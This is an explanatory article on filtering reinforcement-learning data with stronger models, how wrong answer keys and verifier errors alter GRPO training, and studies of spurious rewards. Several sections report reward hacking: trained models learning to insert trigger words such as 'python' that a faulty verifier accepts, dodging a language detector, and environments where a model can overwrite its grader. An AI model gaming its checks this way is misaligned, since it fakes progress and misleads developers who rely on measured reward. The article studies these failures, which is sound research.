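# Filtering training data with a stronger model: effects on reinforcement learning and on the validity of measured results

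## What does it mean to filter training data with a stronger model?

Filtering training data with a stronger model is a way to clean the data used to train a large language model. A developer knows that some training problems are faulty or harmful but has too many to check by hand. So the developer gives them to a filter, a second model that is usually more capable than the one being trained, and drops any problem that the filter cannot solve, answers differently from the answer key, or marks as unclear or unsafe. The model being trained then learns from the remaining problems, often by reinforcement learning, in which it produces outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more probable.

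In a typical case, *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA set out to improve two small models at mathematics. They collected some of their problems from online sources with text-recognition software, which had garbled some questions and answers. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, try each question up to eight times, and kept a question only if R1's most frequent answer matched the key. When people inspected the questions that R1 consistently failed, they often found them ambiguous or garbled. The researchers also dropped questions that R1 could answer briefly, as too easy. About 49,000 problems remained. After the two models trained on these, the smaller model's score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 39.0% to 53.6%, and the larger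 model's from 50.2% to 67.4%.

A score can rise like this for several reasons. The training may have made the model better at mathematics. The test may have become easier, for instance because someone removed hard or faulty questions between the two measurements. Or a language model may have graded the outputs and favoured the way the trained model writes. The second and third explanations are easy to rule out for AceReason-Nemotron, since both scores come from the same questions and a rule-based program can check AIME's whole-number answers. Contamination is harder to rule out, because training collections that developers scrape and recombine from many sources can contain copies or near-copies of test questions (*What Should We Remove?*, 2026). Chen and colleagues removed problems that shared a run of nine words with common benchmarks, which catches copies but can miss paraphrases.

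Better training is then the most likely explanation, but this doesn't show that the filter caused the improvement, because Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after training and did not train one on the unfiltered problems. Such a comparison would also have to account for the number and difficulty of the problems, which the filter changed along with the share of errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared filtered and unfiltered sets of equal size and matched difficulty in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They also warn against ranking datasets by the reward a model earns during training, because that reward depends on labels that may be wrong.

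The easier test and the favourable judge raise a question of validity, or how well a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that a failed task should reflect a genuine limitation of the model, and a passed one a complete and valid solution. An easier test can be more valid. Suppose that 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken, so that no correct solution passes. A model that solves 50 tasks scores 50%. Without the broken tasks, the same model scores 50 out of 70, or 71%. The second score measures the model better, but the 21-point increase comes from removing the broken tasks, not from an improvement in the model.

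### From attempt to update

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a set of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check decides the reward. Earlier methods mostly used a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people would prefer.

1. The developer supplies a sample, meaning one problem together with the answer or tests that will decide the reward.
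2. The model makes a group of attempts at the problem. Chen and colleagues used 8 or 16.
3. A verifier checks each attempt. In mathematics it extracts the final answer and compares it with the key, and in programming it runs the code against the tests.
4. Attempts that pass receive a reward, usually 1, and the others receive 0.
5. An algorithm adjusts the model so that the better-rewarded attempts become more probable and the rest less so.

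Nothing in this loop checks the label or the verifier against the problem itself, so training continues unchanged if either is wrong.

The fifth step needs some baseline for what counts as a good reward on a given problem. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate it, often one as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with the average of the group, and named the result group relative policy optimization (GRPO). If a group of $G$ attempts has rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

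$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Most implementations add a tiny constant below the line, so that a group with identical rewards does not cause a division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt more probable and a negative one less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, so a sound step inside a rejected attempt loses probability along with everything around it. (RLVR and GRPO are separate choices. *Tulu 3* combined verifiable rewards with PPO, while *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO with a reward model.)

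### Eight attempts at one problem

A model attempts a problem eight times, and the correct answer is 12. Two attempts give 12, three make the same mistake and give 15, and the other three give 9, 20 and 31. With 12 in the answer key, the group has two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for the two correct attempts and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for the other six.

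If the key contains 15 by mistake, the three attempts with the slip earn the reward, which raises the mean to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. Those three attempts get +1.29, and all the others get −0.77, including the two correct ones.

| Answer in the key | Two attempts at 12 (correct) | Three attempts at 15 | Three other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (right) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
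| 15 (wrong, and some attempts give it) | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 47 (wrong, and no attempt gives it) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong key in the last row does no such damage. No attempt ends at 47, so all rewards are equal, all advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight attempts. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it cannot. In practice the distinction is not sharp. If a model gives a certain wrong answer one time in ten, a group of eight attempts misses it with a probability of 0.9⁸, about 43%, so the same sample can have no effect in one pass through the data and mislead the model in the next.

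*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on convention. The figures above divide by eight when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do for small samples, changes +1.73 to +1.62. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the standard deviation, which would give the two correct attempts +0.75 under the right key. None of these choices changes the sign of an advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when nearly all attempts in a group succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If only one of the eight attempts had ended at 15, instead of three, the wrong key would have given it +2.65, about twice the advantage each of the three received.

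### What makes a sample bad

In the example, the answer key was wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) distinguishes such annotation errors from verifier errors, where the key is right but the comparison fails. Both produce a mislabelled sample, meaning one on which wrong attempts earn the reward (false positives) or correct attempts don't (false negatives).

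Some answer keys contain obvious errors. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) reports multiple-choice science items in which part of the question appeared as one of the four options and the key listed it as the answer. Other items had no valid option. A key can also be incomplete, listing only one of several valid answers. When Zhu and Kang examined 20 answers that an earlier dataset had recorded as incorrect, they found that eight were correct and had been marked wrong because of incomplete keys or failed comparisons. Such errors matter for accuracy, since a model they trained only on truly wrong answers did 8 to 10% worse than one trained on right ones.

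Failed comparisons are common because the same quantity can be written in many ways. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which a string-matching program may treat as different. It also cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. In these cases the problem and its key are sound, so a filter that removes the sample stops the wrong rewards but discards a good problem. A better comparison would keep it.

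A question can also have more than one reading, while the answer key fits only one. *TACO* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images using tools, uses Google's Gemini-3-Pro to check each prompt for image quality, clarity, and agreement between image and text. It removes prompts that are severely ambiguous or have corrupted images.

In programming, tests serve as the answer key, and they can require details that the task never states. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark task that asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. Training collections are also built from problem reports in public code repositories and the tests that came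 with the original fixes. According to Zhang and colleagues, these collections typically check only that the original fix passes and the unfixed code fails. This check shows that the reward is attainable, but not whether other correct fixes would earn it or whether wrong ones would too. In one of their cases, a patch for the data library pandas ignored an argument it should have handled but still passed every original test.

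Toxic samples can be harmful even when their labels are accurate. Some contain harmful content. For example, a request for malware might come with tests that correctly identify working malware. Others reward harmful behaviour in a harmless task. Gupta and Joshi discuss training environments in which the model can overwrite the program that grades it and so get the reward without doing the work. A filter that only compares answers with answer keys would detect neither problem.

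### Where models enter the pipeline

A language model can write data, filter training data, filter test data, or judge outputs. *MindLoom* (2026) uses models for writing and judging. Its questions are machine-generated, and DeepSeek V3.2, a later DeepSeek model, checks whether an attempt's final answer agrees with the stored one. In the NVIDIA case, R1 also wrote data, which the two small models had been trained on before Chen and colleagues began their work.

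A stronger model can filter training data in several ways. *Teach Me After You Learn It* had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 review every item independently and dropped the items they disagreed on. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes problems that strong models never solve, because they may be impossible. Filtered data can also be reused. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) took most of its mathematics problems from the set that R1 had cleaned for AceReason-Nemotron, so anything R1 missed could carry over into a second training run.

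The same model can filter the training data, filter the test data and judge the answers. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, did all three. It made 128 attempts at each mathematics problem and judged which were correct. Problems with at most six successes qualified for training, and only problems with none qualified for the test sets. If Qwen wrongly rejected every correct attempt at a problem, that problem could enter a test set as unsolved even though Qwen had solved it, and there was no independent judge that might have caught the error. Judges can also be biased when they are related to the model that wrote the training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that such judges often prefer the models that learned from that data.

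### "Stronger" and "same family"

A filter is stronger than the trained model if it does better on the relevant kind of task. R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025, while the two models whose data it filtered scored 39.0% and 50.2%. This advantage can shrink with training, after which the larger of the two models scored 67.4%, almost matching R1. A filter that is good at solving problems also may not be equally good at noticing flawed ones. Some filters are not stronger than the trained model at all. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* used Qwen's own failures to select problems.

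A model family is a group of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or ancestry. Li and colleagues distinguish three degrees of relatedness between a model that writes data and a model that judges, and these apply equally well to a filter. The same model can fill both roles. One model can inherit from the other, either by being trained further from the other's parameters or by learning from its outputs. The two can also be siblings, such as different sizes or versions of GPT, which share a design and most of their training data. R1 and the small NVIDIA models are related by inheritance, even though the small ones use the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Magistral* (2025) shows a closer tie. Its developers trained a 24-billion-parameter model with their own reinforcement learning pipeline, then used that model to re-grade the problem collection. They dropped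 problems where most of the model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key.

Related models may make the same mistakes, so the filter can miss the most harmful errors in the answer key, those that reward the trained model's own mistakes. Suppose the key wrongly lists 15, and the filter model makes the same mistake as the model in the eight-attempt example. The filter model's most frequent answer is then 15, which matches the key, so the problem stays in the training set and three in eight attempts are rewarded for the mistake.

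## When does a wrong reward slow learning, and when does it reverse it?

A wrong reward pushes the model in the wrong direction on one attempt, but the overall direction of training depends on how often wrong attempts earn the reward compared with correct ones.

Suppose that a verifier rewards 80% of correct attempts and 30% of wrong ones. The first figure is its true-positive rate (TPR) and the second its false-positive rate (FPR). Since a reward is either 1 or 0, a correct attempt earns 0.8 on average and a wrong attempt 0.3. The expected gap between them is

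$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$$

This gap is called Youden's index. It equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that is 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, because the verifier rejects 20% of correct attempts and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. A perfect verifier has a gap of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a gap of 0, so the model learns nothing from it, even on a problem the model solves nine times out of ten, where the verifier gives the correct reward 90% of the time.

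GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. In the earlier problem, a quarter of the attempts are correct, so in a large group the imperfect verifier gives an average reward of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425. A correct attempt then scores 0.375 above the average in expectation, and a wrong one scores 0.125 below it. With a perfect verifier, these differences are 0.75 and 0.25, twice as large. In general, the imperfect verifier multiplies the expected differences by the gap $J$. Dividing by the standard deviation changes their size again, but not their sign.

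The gap can also vary between problems. When the key wrongly contains 15, the verifier rejects both correct attempts and rewards three of the six wrong ones, so the gap on that problem is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. When the key contains 47, which no attempt gives, the gap is 0. If a problem has only one right answer, a wrong key cannot produce a positive gap, because no correct attempt matches it. A training set can therefore have a clearly positive average gap even when the gap is negative on many of its problems.

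### Competition between ways of solving a problem

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how the gap affects a whole training run. A model's attempts at a problem vary in wording, but most follow one of a few methods, which the researchers call reasoning modes. Some modes lead to the correct answer and others don't. GRPO makes a mode more probable if its attempts earn more reward than the group's average and less probable if they earn less. Biologists use the same kind of equation, the replicator equation, to describe how natural selection changes the mix of types in a population.

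In the simplest case there is one correct mode and one wrong mode. If $w$ is the probability of the wrong mode, it changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, w^2 (1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The fraction $J/\sigma$ is the average difference in advantage between a correct attempt and a wrong one. One factor of $w(1-w)$ is there because GRPO needs attempts of both kinds to compare. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 hardly moves when the model's parameters change a little.

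Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. The wrong mode dies out if $J$ is positive and takes over if $J$ is negative. If $J$ is zero, nothing pushes the model either way and its accuracy only drifts. The same holds with many modes, where a positive $J$ also concentrates the correct attempts on whichever correct method was most common at the start. The equations imply that a negative $J$ likewise concentrates the wrong attempts on whichever mistake was most common at the start.

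Because learning reaches the same end point for every positive gap, Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the "rate, not fate" of learning. They estimate that a gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but their formulas for late training imply a larger slowdown. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time. If the verifier rejects some correct attempts, the share falls only in inverse proportion to time. With the verifier that has rates of 0.8 and 0.3, reducing the wrong share to 1% would take about four times as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 0.1% would take about thirteen times as many.

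To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped rewards at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. After two passes through the data, it solved 20.8% with a gap of 1, 18.6% with a gap of 0.7, 13.4% with a gap of 0, and 0.16% with a gap of −0.1. These results fit the prediction about the gap's sign well. They don't show whether noise affects only the speed of learning, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues leave open whether those runs would have caught up.

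*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested that prediction with two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Using extra compute for more attempts per problem brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training. The theory concerns training without a time limit, and more attempts per problem are not the same as more training steps, so this result doesn't refute it. But a developer with a limited budget should probably expect noise to cause a lasting loss of accuracy.

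The prediction also fails when developers add a KL penalty, as many do. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting version, and training settles where the penalty balances the effect of the rewards. A smaller gap weakens that effect, so the model settles closer to its starting version. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noisy rewards then lead to a strictly lower final accuracy, however long training lasts. The model still ends up better than it started, as long as the gap is positive.

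Two verifiers with the same gap can also differ in which errors they make. Rad and colleagues compared two with a gap of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when the verifier's only error was rejecting 70% of correct attempts, and 14.6% when its only error was accepting 70% of wrong ones. In the GSM8K experiments, by contrast, false negatives did more damage. The division by $\sigma$ may explain both results, because it makes advantages larger when rewards vary less. For one-sided errors of equal size, rewards vary less under false negatives if the model solves fewer than half the problems it attempts, and less under false positives if it solves more than half. Rad and colleagues' model solved far fewer than half, while even very small models can solve most of GSM8K.

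### Errors shared by a group and errors within it

In Rad and colleagues' experiments, each attempt had its own chance of a wrong reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also analysed errors that affect all attempts in a group together. With probability $p$, every reward of 1 in the group becomes 0 and every 0 becomes 1.

Suppose the group's mean reward is $m$. After the flip it is $1-m$. An attempt with reward $r$ used to differ from the mean by $r-m$, and now differs by

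$$(1-r) - (1-m) = -(r-m)$$

The standard deviation stays the same. The flip therefore reverses the sign of every advantage and changes nothing else. If $A$ is the clean advantage, its expected value under this noise is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

This agrees with the reward gap, since both error rates are $p$ and $J = 1 - 2p$. With $p = 0.2$, the expected advantage of the correct attempts in the earlier example falls from +1.73 to +1.04. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, and above that it is negative, so training discourages correct attempts.

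The result depends on randomly deciding whether to invert the rewards each time a problem comes up. A problem that gets inverted rewards in one pass through the data will probably get correct ones in the next, and over many passes the correct rewards outweigh the inverted ones. A wrong answer key, however, stays wrong in every pass. If a fifth of the problems had permanently inverted rewards, the average signal over the dataset would still be 0.6 of the clean signal, but training on those problems would always favour the wrong attempts.

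At the same error rate, errors that differ between attempts in a group are more disruptive than errors that affect the whole group. If 10% of rewards flip independently, all eight rewards in a group are correct only 43% of the time, compared with 90% when the whole group flips together. A partial flip also does more than reverse the advantages, since it gives some wrong attempts rewards equal to or higher than those of correct ones. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards it received, each flip changes the advantages of the other attempts too. Each attempt's expected reward is the same as under whole-group flips, but its expected advantage may differ.

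The difference is clearest on problems that the model never solves. If all eight attempts are wrong, a whole-group flip turns eight 0s into eight 1s, and the advantages stay at zero. If only one reward flips, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 although it is no better than the rest. The effects of these single flips cancel out over many groups, because any attempt could have received the reward, but they make each update noisier. In most of Plesner and colleagues' comparisons, errors within groups reduced accuracy more than errors shared by the group.

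Real verifiers fall somewhere in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of how strongly verifier failures cluster across eight attempts at the same problem. The result was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means failures are independent and 1 means the verifier fails on all eight attempts or none. Part of this clustering may reflect the difficulty of the problems.

A shared error can also erase the signal without reversing it. Suppose that, in each group, a verifier independently rejects all the correct attempts with probability 0.2 and accepts all the wrong ones with probability 0.3. If only one of these errors happens, all attempts get the same reward and the advantages are zero. By Plesner and colleagues' formula, the advantages are unchanged in 56% of groups, zero in 38% and reversed in 6%. The expected signal is therefore 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.5 of the clean one, which matches the difference between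 the verifier's acceptance rates for correct and wrong attempts, 0.8 − 0.3.

These formulas all describe advantages, but clipping can limit how much an advantage changes the model. Developers often use one batch of attempts for several updates. Once a token's probability has moved a set amount from its value when the model made the attempt, clipping stops that attempt from pushing it further. In Plesner and colleagues' setup, the limits were 0.8 and 1.28 times the original probability.

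Clipping limits only how far a token's probability can move away from its original value. Suppose the probability has risen to 1.35 times the original. A positive advantage then has no further effect on it, but a negative one still pushes it down at full strength. If a wrong reward flips the advantage from positive to negative, the update changes from zero to a full-strength push down, so the factor of $1-2p$ no longer holds. Rad and colleagues show that the difference is negligible for small updates. Clipping also limits how far one batch of wrong rewards can move the model, but the next batch can move it further in the same direction.

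### Random and systematic errors

The results so far treat errors as random, meaning that the chance of a wrong reward depends only on whether the attempt is correct. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of output, such as answers in a certain format. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, looked at which correct answers mathematics verifiers reject. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on answer forms it was meant to handle. Unlike random errors, a model can learn to avoid these, for example by leaving out a space. It can also learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which raises the false-positive rate during training.

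Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by controlling every error in the verifier. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited sums of this kind and check them exactly, so no problem had to appear twice. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four attempts at each problem. They then repeated the training with different errors built into the verifier, using the exact checker to track true accuracy.

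Some of the errors were random. Others followed a rule, such as rejecting correct attempts that used a certain format, accepting answers that were nearly right, or accepting any attempt that contained a certain word. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts on 500 new problems.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
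| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong attempts | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct attempts | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects correct attempts with a displayed formula | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any attempt containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any attempt containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

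In a delay, accuracy lags behind the clean run but ends up close to it. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then levels off well below the clean run, and in a collapse it falls. The OLMo run with half its correct attempts rejected is only loosely a delay, since it ended 13.5 points below the clean run.

Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first nearly all correct answers were in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo confused the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than usual. A model can only avoid false negatives if it can change whatever triggers them. If a verifier rejected every answer to a certain type of problem, the model would learn nothing from those problems.

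Systematic false positives were worse. When answers that were nearly right earned the reward, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, and training stalled.

The collapse with "python" is more surprising, because that verifier still accepted every correct attempt. Its true-positive rate was therefore 1, and the reward gap could not be negative. Rad and colleagues' condition doesn't protect against this collapse, because it assumes that all wrong attempts are equally likely to be rewarded. Here the verifier accepted every wrong attempt that contained "python" and rejected every one that didn't. Writing "python" is also probably easier to learn than addition, because it works on every problem, while each sum needs a new calculation.

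The word "Certainly" was just as easy to add but did far less damage. Egashira and colleagues found that this was because models rewarded for "Certainly" put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, while models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result. To measure this difference, they defined a phrase's conditional advantage as the average advantage, according to the exact checker, of the attempts that contain it. A positive value means that attempts with the phrase are correct more often than attempts without it.

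They then trained OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers. Rewarding a phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if the phrase was common at the start. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of attempts and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of attempts. The phrase disappeared, and the model reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread and led to plateaus. For example, the model trained with "to the result" ended at 68% accuracy.

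A verifier's initial error rate therefore poorly predicts its effect on training. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted nearly right answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that earned the reward, yet both models ended up worse than with the full range, probably because the one-sided reward taught them to overshoot or undershoot. How reliably a wrong answer earns the reward also matters. When "python" earned the reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

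Using the exact checker in one step out of ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse required using it in every second step.

The pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but it depends on what the model already tends to write. A version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions never produced "python", so the faulty rule had no effect on it. These rules are artificial and the task is simple, but there is some evidence that real verifiers cause similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a language model as the verifier, in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the verifier tended to accept it.

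A developer may not notice such a failure, because the measured reward keeps rising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted attempts. Detecting them requires an outside check of correctness.

Wrong answer keys are systematic errors, but each is tied to one problem, so learning to answer 15 there earns no reward elsewhere. If the keys are wrong in unrelated ways, the model has no general habit to learn from them, and Gupta and Joshi find that such errors tend to lower accuracy gradually or do limited harm. Keys that share a mistake are more dangerous. If a program rounded all of them down, for example, rounding down would earn the reward on every affected problem, much as "python" did.

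### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs may be able to correct the rewards and keep all the data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this.

The backward correction changes the rewards so that their averages come out right. The standard formula subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by the gap:

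$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the verifier that accepts correct attempts at a rate of 0.8 and wrong ones at a rate of 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.3 / 0.5 = −0.6. A correct attempt then receives 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages, although any single reward may still be wrong.

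The forward correction instead changes how strongly each attempt moves the model, and needs only the false-negative rate. If that rate is 0.2, accepted attempts get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8. The average weight for correct attempts is then 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. For wrong attempts, with a false-positive rate of 0.3, it is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less probable, and correct attempts become more probable because the probabilities must add up to one. A different false-positive rate would change the −0.5 but not its sign, as long as the verifier accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck the attempts that a rule-based verifier rejected.

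El Mansouri and colleagues point out that the backward correction alone has no effect in standard GRPO. Rewards of 1.4 and −0.6 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. Their method therefore also replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the verifier's errors. In the example where a quarter of the attempts are correct, the corrected rewards have a variance of about 0.98. The verifier's errors account for 0.79 of this, which leaves 0.19, the variance under a perfect verifier.

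In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by the gap, so a gap of 0.5 doubles them all. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. It can still be useful, for example by restoring the strength of the rewards relative to a KL penalty, and both groups report higher accuracy with their corrections than without. But it can't fix an advantage that has the wrong sign, because it multiplies every advantage by the same positive number.

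The corrections assume that the gap is positive, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct, not on its wording, and that the developer knows the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated these rates on a fifth of the training problems, using correct solutions and copies into which they had inserted mistakes. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. But inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the trained model's own, and an estimate made before training becomes outdated if the model learns to trigger false positives.

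Errors that depend on the question cause a more basic problem. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows each question its own error rates, but their experiments used one pair of rates for all questions. Suppose that 80 of 100 problems have perfect keys and 20 have wrong keys, and that half of the wrong attempts on those 20 match the key. If the model is equally accurate on both groups, the overall true-positive rate is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.1, a gap of 0.7. The correction divides by this gap, which strengthens the signal by 43% on all 100 problems. This speeds up learning on the 80 problems with perfect keys. On the other 20, the gap is −0.5, so the correction also strengthens the push towards wrong answers by 43%.

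Using separate error rates for each problem would avoid this, since dividing by a gap of −0.5 would correct the signal's sign. But the developer would have to know that a problem's answer key is wrong to know that its gap is negative, and could then repair the key or drop the problem.

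## How much accuracy do mislabelled samples cost?

A wrong answer key misleads the model on one problem, but the model still learns from the others. Researchers disagree about how much wrong keys lower accuracy overall. In 2025, two groups reported that some models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong rewards as from right ones. In 2026, Zhu and Kang used a stronger model to recheck the supposedly wrong labels behind one of these results. Many of the labels turned out to be right, and training on the ones that were actually wrong reduced accuracy much more.

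### Learning from wrong rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on mathematics problems and inverted all the rewards on a randomly chosen share of them. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with rewards inverted on 40% of the training problems. Training collapsed at 50%, where the rewards carry no information about correctness.

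Lv and colleagues suspected that attempts with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they rewarded 40 phrases such as "First I need to" instead of checking answers. The model still peaked at 70.21%, then declined because its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering. They concluded that the model had learned to reason in pretraining and that reinforcement learning mostly brought out that ability. Llama-3.1-8B, which is weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less noise, and Gupta and Joshi list it as collapsing at 30%.

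Two weeks later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that they had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with extra mathematical pretraining, using GRPO and several kinds of reward. For wrong labels, they used the model's most frequent answer to each training problem, keeping only the problems where that answer differed from the answer key. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

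| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all attempts) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced part of these gains to a habit learned in pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 61% of the answers with code and 28% of those without. Training with wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without further training. But code was not the only cause, because the gain from wrong labels on MATH-500 persisted even when answers containing Python received no reward.

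Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though they favour no attempt on average. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's original probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.72. Once it does, negative advantages stop pushing it down, while positive ones still push it up. Clipping therefore tends to favour tokens the model already prefers. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance.

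*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) to training that activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model because more of its attempts are correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of the model OLMo-2 learned from identical attempts with identical random rewards, and one still gained more on average than the other.

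In all these accounts, much of the gain depends on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning, so a gain from wrong labels is weak evidence that labels don't matter. Wrong and random rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested. Qwen also did clearly better with correct labels on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with such rewards as a control.

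Lv and colleagues measured 5% accuracy for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% with a different prompt. Much of the rise to 72% in Lv and colleagues' experiment was therefore probably the model learning to give its answers in the expected form. The noise removed about 5% of the total gain from a starting accuracy of 5%, and the same loss would be 11% of the gain from 41.6%.

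### Rechecking the wrong labels

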